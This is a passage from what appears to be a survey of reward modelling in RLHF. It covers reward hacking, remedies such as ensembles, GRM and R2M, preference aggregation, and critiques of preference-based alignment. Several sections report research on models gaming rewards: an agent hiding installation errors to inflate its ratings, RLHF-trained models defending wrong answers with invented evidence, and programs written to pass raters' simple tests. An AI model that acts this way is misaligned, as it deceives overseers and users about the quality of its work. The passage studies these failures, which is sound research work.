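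The 25 models in each set had nearly the same accuracy on familiar data, with a standard deviation of about one percentage point or less. Yet two models with different pretraining gave their top scores to different answers out of 16 more than half the time. Models with the same pretraining agreed more often, so they made a less useful ensemble. The table shows best-of-n results for Reddit summaries with the largest reward models. Each result is a win rate over the reference policy, as scored by a still larger reward model.

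| Reward | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Average single model | 85.3% |
| Five models, same pretraining | 87.3% |
| Five models, different pretraining | 90.0% |

The larger reward model was trained on the same comparisons, so it could share the ensemble's errors. Eisenstein and colleagues therefore also used Google's PaLM 2 as a judge. Its judgements also favoured the ensembles over single models, but they showed more overoptimisation in the policies trained with reinforcement learning.

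Some kinds of exploitation persisted with every ensemble. In the human comparisons, about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected assistant answers contained lists. After training against the ensemble, the policy used lists about half the time. Summaries doubled in length, and so did the longest stretch of wording they shared with the original post. When the reward was factual consistency, summaries became shorter and left out numbers, since a vague summary contains fewer claims that could be wrong. All the reward models extrapolated in the same direction, so there was no disagreement for the cautious rules to penalise.

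A simple calculation shows how shared errors limit an ensemble. Suppose a share s of each model's error variance is common to all the models and the rest is independent. Averaging k models leaves

remaining error variance = s + (1 − s)/k

In the earlier example with normal noise, the answer that one reward model ranks highest out of 1,000 has an average quality of 2.29. Averaging five models would raise this to 2.96 if all their errors were independent. If the models share half of their error variance, five models give 2.56, and no number of models can give more than 2.65. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) similarly proves that, as the ensemble grows, the policy converges to the one that is optimal for the models' average reward, including any bias they share.

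Differences in method help reconcile the two studies. Coste and colleagues added random label errors, which affect separately trained models somewhat differently, and measured quality with a model that could share some of the proxy reward models' biases. Eisenstein and colleagues used human labels and looked for specific patterns in model outputs. The results show that an ensemble corrects random errors well but does a poor job of correcting a bias that all its members learned.

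Taking the lowest score also requires the models' scores to be on a comparable level. Pairwise comparisons determine only the differences between scores for the same prompt, so one model might score every answer to a prompt 5 points lower than the others. The lowest score would then always come from that model, and the ensemble would have no effect. Eisenstein and colleagues prevent this by adding a small penalty during training that pulls the sum of each pair's two scores towards zero.

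### Training a more robust reward model

Some remedies change what a single reward model learns. Besides Hong and colleagues' penalty on average scores, one of the best tested is the Generalizable Reward Model (GRM), from *Regularizing Hidden States Enables Learning Generalizable Reward Model for LLMs*. A new scoring layer starts with random weights, and training it can distort what the language model already represents. GRM therefore keeps the layer that predicts text and trains both layers together:

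loss = (1 − α) · preference loss + α · text-generation loss

In the most reliable version, the text-generation loss simply rewards the model for making the chosen answers probable.

The researchers, Yang, Ding and colleagues, derive this loss from a form of adversarial training, in which the reward model has to fit the comparisons while a policy looks for high scores:

minimise over r: preference loss + γ · max over π of [ average score − β · KL(π ‖ π₀) ]

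The best policy for a given reward function r has a known formula. Substituting that formula into the training objective removes the adversary and, under some further assumptions, leaves text-generation losses. GRM then relaxes the link between policy and reward that this derivation relies on, so the derivation is a reason to try the method but doesn't guarantee that it resists exploitation.

Their experiments compare several remedies on the same data. All the reward models in the table start from the 2-billion-parameter Gemma model. Two of the benchmarks differ from the training data: HHH-Alignment, which tests helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, and MT-Bench, which contains human preferences between chat answers.

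| Reward model | HHH-Alignment, 400,000 comparisons | MT-Bench, 400,000 comparisons | HHH-Alignment, 40,000 comparisons | MT-Bench, 40,000 comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 73.4% | 71.2% | 70.3% | 69.1% |
| Required margin between scores | 75.0% | 72.6% | 69.8% | 71.0% |
| Label smoothing | 72.1% | 71.2% | 68.8% | 71.9% |
| Ensemble of three | 76.8% | 73.7% | 72.2% | 71.1% |
| GRM | 79.8% | 73.4% | 78.7% | 73.0% |

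Label smoothing, which discourages extreme confidence in any one comparison, didn't help consistently. GRM's advantage was largest with little data. With 400,000 comparisons, the ensemble did slightly better than GRM on MT-Bench and about equally well on RewardBench.

GRM also helped in optimisation. When 7-billion-parameter reward models chose among up to 405 answers, the gold score rose by 1.5 with GRM and by 0.5 with the ordinary reward model. In reinforcement learning, the gold score began to fall early with the other methods but kept rising with GRM. The gold model supplied the labels used to train these reward models, so the experiment can't reveal any bias they learned from it.

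*Bradley–Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) repeated this kind of test with the same gold model, but with prompts from a different source than the reward models' training data. GRM's gold score still rose in reinforcement learning but now fell in best-of-n selection as n increased. ODIN, which scores quality and length separately so that developers can discard the length score, improved slightly in best-of-n but got worse in reinforcement learning.

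SMORM trains one network on both pairwise comparisons and people's ratings of separate qualities, such as helpfulness, correctness and verbosity. One output learns from the comparisons in the usual way, and another predicts the ratings. Because both outputs use the same internal representation, the ratings also influence the comparison score. A padded answer might win comparisons but get poor ratings for verbosity, and training on both pushes the network toward representing padding separately from substance.

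SMORM had the highest gold scores in both tests, and using the comparison score alone worked about as well as averaging it with the predicted ratings. Training two separate networks and averaging their scores worked less well. In best-of-n, this approach did worse than an ordinary reward model because the network trained on the scarce ratings was weak. Zhang and colleagues prove that under SMORM a high comparison score implies a minimum average predicted rating, assuming the two kinds of label are positively correlated. The predicted ratings can also be wrong.

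An adversarial policy can search for answers that the reward model overrates, as the "Hacker" policy does in *Adversarial Reward Auditing*. Retraining the reward model on those answers could remove those particular errors. But a high score alone doesn't show that an answer is overrated, so a person or some other reliable check has to separate the exploits from the good answers.

Reward models that reason in writing before they score can do some checking themselves, for instance by redoing a calculation. Aggarwal and colleagues trained better policies with such a model than with a conventional one, although that model was also given several answers at once. But reasoning doesn't prevent exploitation, as the collapse in Lai and colleagues' experiment showed. Reasoning can help a model apply facts it has already learned, but it doesn't add information about how much people care about each fact.

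### Comparing the current policy's answers

Collecting new comparisons from the trained policy helps find the reward model's most important errors. In the example with one flawed answer in 10,000, only about 0.02% of random pairs from the reference policy contain one flawed and one sound answer. After training with a KL penalty and β = 0.5, 43% of the policy's pairs do. A few dozen new comparisons would then expose a flaw that a thousand from the reference policy would probably have missed.

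Christiano and colleagues found in 2017 that collecting comparisons throughout training prevented this kind of exploitation. Gao and colleagues' fitted curves can be used to estimate how large the benefit could be for language models. In the earlier example with a = 0.5 and b = 0.2, the gain from one reward model peaks at 0.90. Covering the same distance in four stages, with a new reward model for each, would add b·d·log 4, or 1.24, for a total of 2.14. This total is extrapolated from the curves and has not been measured.

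Repeatedly collecting new comparisons is slow and expensive, and each retrained reward model may have new flaws. New comparisons also can't correct a preference that labellers really have, such as a taste for flattery.

The way developers choose pairs matters as well. A common method draws N answers, has a judge pick the best and pairs it with another of the N. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data*, analyse what a reward model learns from such pairs. In the simplest case, the loser is a separate random answer. If F is the share of answers that are no better than y, and no single answer is very common, the fitted score is approximately

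r(x, y) = (N − 1) · log F(x, y) + constant

This preserves the true ranking but widens the gaps between scores as N grows. An answer at the 90th percentile scores 0.6 points above one at the 50th when N is 2, and 8.8 points above it when N is 16. Wider gaps make the order easier to learn from few labels.

But a large N also leaves out many comparisons. When N is 2, both answers come from the worse half in a quarter of pairs. When N is 16, that happens only if all 16 answers come from the worse half, which is one in 65,536 draws. The choice of loser affects how many pairs compare two answers from the top tenth, which are exactly the comparisons needed for a well-trained policy. When N is 2, 1% of pairs do. When N is 16, about 5% do if the loser is picked at random from the other 15, but almost none do if the loser is the worst of the 16.

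Pukdee and colleagues recommend a larger N when labels are scarce and a smaller one when generating answers is the main cost. They also recommend choosing a source that produces many answers between the two quality levels the reward model will have to tell apart. Their theory assumes a judge who always identifies the best answer and concerns how well the reward model learns, so it doesn't show how much exploitation these choices would prevent.

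### Updating the reward model without new labels

*Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (Huang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a reward model that had accidentally learned to give high scores to answers containing apologies. The policy kept apologising because apologies earned inflated rewards, and training collapsed.

Their remedy, R2M, gives the reward model access to the policy's internal states, the lists of numbers that the policy computes while processing an answer. There is some reason to expect this to help. The researchers hand-sorted answers to 100 prompts into exploitative and normal ones. The average similarity of the policy's internal states was 0.67 between two exploitative answers, 0.75 between two normal ones, and 0.45 between one of each.

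At each training step in the chat experiments, the policy writes eight answers to each of 64 prompts. The reward model scores each answer by combining its own representation of the answer with the policy's internal states. After the policy update, R2M pairs the highest- and lowest-scoring answers to each prompt as winner and loser, and trains the reward model on these pairs. An extra term in the loss widens the score gaps between answers to the same prompt. Only the reward model's scoring layer and the part that reads the policy's internal states change, so each update takes little compute.

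The table shows results for an 8-billion-parameter Llama policy on AlpacaEval 2, all with the same reinforcement learning algorithm.

| Reward model | Length-controlled win rate |
|---|---|
| Fixed | 28.4% |
| Trained further on existing comparisons beforehand | 30.5% |
| Scoring layer updated during training | 31.0% |
| R2M without updates | 24.4% |
| R2M with random noise in place of internal states | 25.4% |
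| R2M | 34.5% |

The internal states therefore helped, but only after the reward model had been trained to use them. The reward model's accuracy on held-out UltraFeedback pairs also rose from 72.3% to 78.6%.

R2M learns from pairs that contain no new human judgements. If an apology earns the highest score, R2M labels it the winner, and the update could strengthen the error it should remove. The higher accuracy suggests this didn't happen often on UltraFeedback, which also supplied the training prompts. But Huang and colleagues don't report testing whether R2M would have corrected the reward model that favoured apologies.

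### Which remedies have people tested?

Most of these experiments used a model in place of people to judge the optimised answers.

| Remedy | Judge of the optimised answers | New information about people's preferences |
|---|---|---|
| KL penalty, early stopping | People; gold models | None |
| Pessimistic alternative to best-of-n | Known correct answers | None |
| Ensembles | Gold model; larger reward model and PaLM 2 | None |
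| GRM | Gold model | None |
| SMORM | Gold model | Ratings of separate qualities |
| R2M | GPT-4 | None |
| Fresh comparisons | True scores in games and simulated robot tasks | Judgements of the current policy's answers |

Percentages for different remedies can be compared only if they come from the same experiment. The tests of GRM's accuracy included human comparisons, but the test of the answers it selected did not.

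Remedies that add no new information have to treat unfamiliar good answers and unfamiliar bad ones alike. Suppose again that an answer is equally likely to be worth 3 or −3, and that the alternative is known to be worth 1. A cautious method chooses the known answer and gets a value of 1. If people's judgements showed what the uncertain answer was worth, the policy could give that answer when it was worth 3 and the known one otherwise, for an average of 2.

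## Would a perfect predictor of comparisons represent human values?

A perfect reward model would predict every comparison correctly, including comparisons of the optimised policy's own answers. Where people disagree, it would give the exact share who would choose each answer. A policy trained on its scores would have no prediction errors to exploit, but the training could still serve people badly, because a choice between two answers is an incomplete record of what is good for the people affected.

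### When people disagree

Suppose a chatbot can answer a question with A or B. On a scale from 0 to 1, 60% of users value A at 0.9 and B at 0.8. The other 40% also value B at 0.8, but A seriously harms them and is worth 0. If everyone picks the answer that is better for them, A wins 60% of comparisons, and the Bradley-Terry model scores it log(0.6/0.4), or 0.41 points, above B. With a KL penalty weight of 0.1 and a reference policy that gives the two answers equally often, the optimal policy answers A 98% of the time. Yet A's average value to users is only 0.54, compared with 0.80 for B.

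The comparisons don't show this harm, because the minority would make the same choices if A were worth 0.79 to them instead of 0. A would then have the higher average, at 0.86. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, prove that when people simply pick what is better for them, no method can always rank answers by average benefit from comparisons alone, even with unlimited data. They trace the problem to hidden context, meaning anything that affects a choice but is missing from the reward model's input, such as who the rater is. In their example, a chatbot advises students on college admissions. Most of its customers are well off and would rather not read about Pell Grants, which are for low-income students, so training teaches the chatbot to mention the grants less. Most users gain slightly, but the students who need the money lose a great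 deal.

Siththaranjan and colleagues also work out which voting rule the training applies. If people compare all pairs equally often, and a mild penalty keeps the scores finite, the scores rank answers by their Borda count:

Borda count of an answer = average, over the other answers, of the share of people who prefer it

This ranking depends on which other answers people compared. If we add an answer C that is worth 0.5 to everyone, the majority ranks the answers A, B, C, and the minority ranks them B, C, A.

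| Answer | Share preferring it to A | Share preferring it to B | Share preferring it to C | Borda count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| B | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| C | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

B now scores highest, although nobody has changed their mind about A or B. The majority could restore A's lead by pretending to prefer C to B, which would cut B's count to 40%. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that raters can have such an incentive to misreport their preferences.

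Pooling works better when differences between people resemble random noise. If the noise is independent and has the same distribution for every answer, the scores rank answers by average benefit under mild conditions. In the example, the distribution differs between answers, because people agree about B and disagree sharply about A.

### How much benefit pooling can lose

Real choices are less consistent than in the example, and the inconsistency carries some information about strength of preference, because people pick a slightly better answer less reliably than a much better one. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) models this by giving each person their own Bradley-Terry model, in which an answer's score is κ · u, where u is the benefit to that person, between 0 and 1, and κ measures how reliably people choose what is better for them. (The paper writes κ as β,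 which could be confused here with the KL penalty weight.) In the 60/40 example, the minority almost always picks B, so A wins overall only if the majority picks A more than 83% of the time. With κ at 20, the majority picks A 88% of the time, and A wins 53% of all comparisons. With κ at 10, the majority picks A 73% of the time, and B wins 56% of all comparisons.

Gölz and colleagues measure the remaining loss by distortion, which is the best achievable average benefit divided by the average benefit of the trained policy. A policy that always answers A in the example has a ratio of 0.80/0.54, or 1.48. The distortion of a training method is its worst ratio over all possible populations. With one comparison per person and many possible answers, no method can guarantee a distortion below

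D(κ) = (κ/2) · (1 + exp(−κ)) / (1 − exp(−κ))

This is 1.08 when κ is 1, 2.5 when κ is 5 and 5.0 when κ is 10.

The proof balances a few people with a lot at stake against many with little. Suppose κ is 10 and 4.8% of people value one special answer at 1 and all others at 0. The remaining 95.2% value the special answer at 0 and all others at 0.01. Every comparison then splits 50/50, so no one can tell from the data which answer is special. Yet the special answer's average value is 0.048, five times that of any other answer.

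Nash learning, the method of Munos and colleagues that trains a policy to win comparisons against any rival, achieves the best possible guarantee. The argument is short. For benefits between 0 and 1,

P(x preferred to y) − 1/2 ≤ κ · ( L · u(x) − ℓ · u(y) )

L is 1/4, the steepest slope of the curve 1/(1 + exp(−z)), and ℓ is the curve's average slope between 0 and κ. The Nash policy wins at least half its comparisons with the most beneficial policy. Averaging the inequality over people and over both policies' answers therefore gives

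0 ≤ L · (average benefit of the Nash policy) − ℓ · (best average benefit)

The distortion is at most L/ℓ, which equals D(κ). The result also holds under a KL limit if the same limit applies to the rival policies. But the guarantee is modest, since with κ at 20 in the 60/40 example, a Nash policy without a KL limit always answers A too, because A wins most comparisons.

Ordinary RLHF has a weaker guarantee. Without a KL limit, its distortion is at most D(κ)², and for large κ it is at least about κ. With a KL limit, distortion can grow exponentially in κ. Gölz and colleagues' construction shows why, using κ = 10 here. Nearly everyone values answer c at 1, a at 0.1 and b at 0, while one person in 5,000 values b at 1 and both a and c at 0. If almost all the comparisons are between c and either a or b, b wins slightly more often than a because of the few people who value it, so it gets a higher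 score. If the reference policy almost never gives c and the KL limit keeps c rare, the policy has to choose between a and b. It chooses b, whose average benefit is 500 times lower.

These are worst cases, so they don't show how much benefit deployed chatbots lose. Average benefit is also a debatable goal. Siththaranjan and colleagues note that the Borda count gives little weight to extreme likes and dislikes, which fails the low-income students in their example. But they add that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

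### What raters cannot see

Even if everyone wanted the same thing, a rater might not know which answer provides it. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, analyse agents whose raters see only part of what happened, such as a log file. In their model the rater forms a belief about the unseen events and compares the expected values of the two runs. With unlimited comparisons, RLHF then learns

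learned value of a run = Σ (probability the rater gives to each possible run, given what they saw) × (true value of that run)

One of their examples is an agent that installs software and can suppress error messages. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a successful installation is worth 6, a failure with a visible error −2, a hidden failure −3 and no attempt 0, and that half of all attempts succeed. When the log doesn't mention the software, the rater thinks there is a 10% chance that the agent hid a failure and a 90% chance that it never tried, so the rater values that log at −0.3.

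| Behaviour | True average value | Average value to the rater |
|---|---|---|
| Install and show errors | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| Install and hide errors | 1.50 | 2.85 |
| Don't install | 0.00 | −0.30 |

RLHF would teach the agent to hide errors. A more accurate reward model would not help, because the rater reasons consistently and the reward model already predicts their choices perfectly. A more suspicious rater would help, because a rater who puts the chance of a hidden failure above two thirds would rate showing errors highest.

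Too much suspicion causes a different problem. In Lang and colleagues' second example, a successful installation normally leaves no message, so a sceptical rater assumes that the agent did nothing. The agent learns to produce a long log that nobody wants, to prove that it did the work. Lang and colleagues call this overjustification, and they call hiding errors deceptive inflation. They prove that if the same events always look the same to the rater, a policy that is best only by RLHF's measure must show at least one of these faults compared with a policy that is truly best but not best by RLHF's measure.

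Knowing exactly what raters believe doesn't always solve the problem. A successful installation produces the same log whether or not the agent had switched error messages off. The comparisons therefore reveal only an average of the values of these two possibilities, and a reward function that strongly favours switching the messages off can fit the data perfectly. In small simulations with artificial raters, the ordinary method failed in all four cases, and a method that accounted for the raters' beliefs found the best policy in three. Lang and colleagues attribute one of those three successes to luck, since their theory predicted that the data would not determine the answer.

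### Did training teach models to mislead people?

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether training makes mistakes harder for people to spot. In one task, a model answered questions about a long story and argued for its answers. Thirty-five raters had three minutes to judge each answer, with the story available. In the other task, ten students had ten minutes to judge a program and could run their own tests. Wen and colleagues trained the question-answering model with two reward models, one built from votes on Chatbot Arena and one from people's judgements of similar answers. For programming, the reward was passing the two simplest tests, which imitated how the students checked programs. The table shows changes after training, in percentage points.

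| Task and reward | Answers that raters approved | Raters' error rate | Wrong answers that raters accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, Chatbot Arena reward | +9.4 | +7.4 | +23.5 |
| Questions, task-specific reward | +6.0 | +15.6 | +24.1 |
| Programming, simple tests | +14.3 | +14.4 | +18.3 |

Correctness barely improved. *The Policy Cliff* (2025) reports a change of −1.8 for the Chatbot Arena reward. The trained models defended wrong answers with selective or invented evidence and wrote faulty programs that passed every test the students tried.

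In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll dispute what this shows about ordinary training. They found in the published code that the reward models never saw the story. The policy saw only a short opening, which lacked the information needed to answer the question in about 86% to 88% of cases. It therefore couldn't learn the right answers, but it could still learn to sound convincing. When Chandna and colleagues repeated the training, the policy gave the same letter, A or B, about 98% of the time.

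Chandna and colleagues then retrained with the Chatbot Arena reward, using a newer Llama model that reasoned before answering and giving both the policy and the reward model the full story. As the reward rose, accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they cut the story again and kept the other changes, accuracy stayed near chance but no longer fell as the reward rose. The missing text therefore explains why the policy couldn't learn to answer correctly, but it doesn't explain all of the original result. When asked, the original study's first author said that the reward model had no story because the human judges in earlier work hadn't seen the whole story either. Chandna and colleagues answer that those judges had other aids.

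Chandna and colleagues retrained models in only one of the three settings and didn't repeat the study with human raters, so the human results still stand for the models Wen and colleagues tested. Those results are best read as evidence about rewards given without a way to check the facts, which is the situation Lang and colleagues describe. They provide little evidence about how often RLHF misleads people when the reward model has the relevant information. Chandna and colleagues also accept that optimising for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead.

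*Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports a similar pattern from a different experiment. After RLHF, more than 80% of answers received the top satisfaction rating, a 48% increase. In a marketplace scenario, the model also used more empty rhetoric, vague wording, unverified claims and true but misleading statements.

### Choices that depend on circumstances

A perfect predictor would also reproduce any accidental influences on people's choices. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, had 50 people choose between chatbot answers and then explain their choices. In 200 cases, the explanation page showed the rejected answer as the one they had picked. Participants missed 91% of these swaps and often gave reasons for preferring the answer they had rejected. This suggests that many of the choices reflected no firm preference, and that asking people for reasons is a poor check. The 91% is not an error rate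 for the labels, because people made their choices before the swap.

Wu tested the effect of unstable labels by randomly reversing some of the labels in a public dataset. For a small reward model, the average score gap between winners and losers halved when 16% of labels were wrong. For a larger one, it halved at 33%. Accuracy fell by only 0.9 points with 10% of labels reversed. Errors did much more harm in the closest pairs, where people are probably least sure. Because the reversals were artificial, the experiment measures how sensitive reward models are to bad labels, not how many bad labels real datasets contain.

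Random mistakes partly cancel out in a large dataset, but a shared influence does not. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, propose an audit for one such influence, the strain of reading distressing material for long periods. They suspect that strained raters come to favour answers that offer immediate, unconditional emotional support. If a share f of the labels comes from raters in this state, and the state raises their chance of preferring such an answer by δ, then

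overall preference = usual preference + f · δ

With f at 20% and δ at 15 points, a 50% preference becomes 53%, no matter how many labels the developer collects. This produces a score gap of 0.12. With a KL penalty weight of 0.1, that gap multiplies the optimal policy's odds of giving the supportive answer by 3.3. Shared working conditions would also make the data seem more precise than they are. If raters work in groups of 200 and the correlation within each group is 0.1, 1,000 raters provide about as much information as 48 independent ones.

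All of these values are illustrative. Researchers and journalists have documented severe strain among content moderators, but there is little direct evidence about people who compare chatbot answers, and nobody has measured f, δ or the correlation for them. The most direct test would be to check whether raters' preferences drift as they see more distressing content, but only the companies and their contractors hold the records needed for it. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk plan a pilot on three public versions of one language model, using 200 prompts. The pilot would test whether their measures of emotional style are reliable, but it couldn't show that raters' strain caused any differences between the versions.

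### Are preferences the right target?

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) argues that raters' preferences would be the wrong target for aligning an AI system even if the raters agreed, saw everything and chose calmly. It criticises what it calls the preferentist approach, which treats people as roughly maximising the satisfaction of their preferences and counts a system as aligned if it satisfies those preferences.

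Their first objection is that preferences aren't basic, because people construct them from reasons and from concepts such as kindness or fairness. A recorded choice leaves those reasons out. Someone may prefer a blunt medical answer because they value honesty, or because they are in a hurry. When they have more time tomorrow, only the first reason will still favor a blunt answer.

Using a single score also means assuming that people can rank any two answers. Suppose a person compares an honest reply to a grieving friend with a comforting one and judges neither better. If the two were equal, a slightly better-worded version of the honest reply would have to beat the comforting one, but many people would still be unable to choose. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe such values as incommensurable and suggest representations that allow gaps in the ranking. When people are forced to choose, the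 gap appears in the data as a 50% split, which a reward model can't distinguish from a tie.

Preferences also change, partly in response to the system trying to satisfy them. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) argues that a standard based only on satisfying preferences can't distinguish a system that respects people's wishes from one that reshapes them to suit itself. Even a stable, complete preference may be one nobody should help satisfy, such as a wish to cheat a business partner.

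Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would instead align each system with the standards of its social role, and have the people affected negotiate those standards. For example, a good assistant pays attention to what its user wants but doesn't treat every want as an instruction.

Defenders of comparisons can accept much of this. Comparisons may only need to show which answers do a job well, while written rules set the limits and people monitor the results. A developer can use the score this way without treating it as a theory of the good. Raters often judge by instructions, as InstructGPT's did, so their choices partly record how well an answer meets a standard. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues themselves accept reward learning for narrow tasks where people are willing to trade off their values against each other. But they object that applied work tends to confuse judgements about a particular standard with overall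 preferences, and that a general-purpose assistant has no narrow task.

The disagreement therefore depends on how much a role and its rules can settle in advance. For summarising a report, they settle most questions, and comparisons can settle the rest. They settle far less for a chatbot that advises someone on leaving a marriage, where the choice between values that the rules leave open would have to depend on the score.

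Many researchers haven't taken a clear position. Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, read 94 papers on aligning AI with values and found that most leave values undefined and use preferences as a substitute. They drew their sample from papers that cite four well-known works on training assistants and learning from preferences, so the sample probably overstates how common this practice is across the field.

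### What the proposed repairs would fix

A system that can tell its users apart can give them different answers. In the 60/40 example, giving A to the majority and B to the minority raises the average benefit to 0.86, more than either answer achieves alone. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, train one policy that uses each user's membership in predefined groups, which may overlap. With enough data, this policy meets Gölz and colleagues' bound D(κ) within every group at once. The error from limited data shrinks with the square root of the number of people sampled from a group, so small groups get the weakest guarantee.

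Brodkey and colleagues tested the method by simulating one comparison per person from people's ratings of four coffees. Distortion in the worst-served group averaged 1.08, compared with 1.28 for Nash learning. The method closes the gap caused by averaging over people whose needs differ in known ways. If knowing people's groups doesn't help predict what they need, the guarantee is no better than for a single shared policy. Personalisation also doesn't help when an answer to one user harms somebody else.

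A system that has no information about who is asking can still learn where people disagree. Siththaranjan and colleagues' distributional models predict a range of scores for each answer instead of one number. They trained these models on data in which some raters had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness, without labels showing which was which. An ordinary reward model scored the harmful answer higher on 25% of prompts designed to trick a chatbot. With a distributional model that scored each answer by the bottom of its range, this fell to 13%, and accuracy on helpfulness fell from 68% to 66%. This helps a developer avoid answers that some raters strongly reject, but it doesn't show which raters are right.

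An explicit social-choice rule, such as the one behind Nash learning, removes the influence of which pairs people happened to compare, but it can't recover how strongly people prefer one option to another, which comparisons leave out. Numerical ratings can record this. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that fitting the ratings directly recovers the average benefit, provided that a rating of 4 means the same benefit whoever gives it.

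To help raters judge what they can't see, Lang and colleagues suggest combining many cheap judgements with a few expensive ones made with full information, or letting raters question the policy about what it did. The second idea works only if the policy answers truthfully, and nobody knows how to guarantee that. For unstable choices, Wu recommends asking raters how confident they are, checking their choices for consistency and having them state their criteria before they choose. Replacing raters with language models would not easily fix this. Most of the 15 models that Wu tested detected when someone calmly misreported their earlier choice, but under open pressure to change their choice they typically did so about 91% of the time.

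Written principles deal with preferences that a system shouldn't satisfy. *Position* (2026) proposes a fixed minimum of accuracy, honesty and lawfulness, with room above it for different tastes and legitimate differences in values. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) discusses a similar idea, "personalisation within bounds", in which people can adjust a model as they like, as long as it follows the community's rules. Someone still has to choose the rules, and raters or other models have to judge whether an answer follows them. In the 60/40 example, a rule against seriously harming any user would exclude A no matter how many people preferred it, but only if whoever applies the rule knows about the harm.
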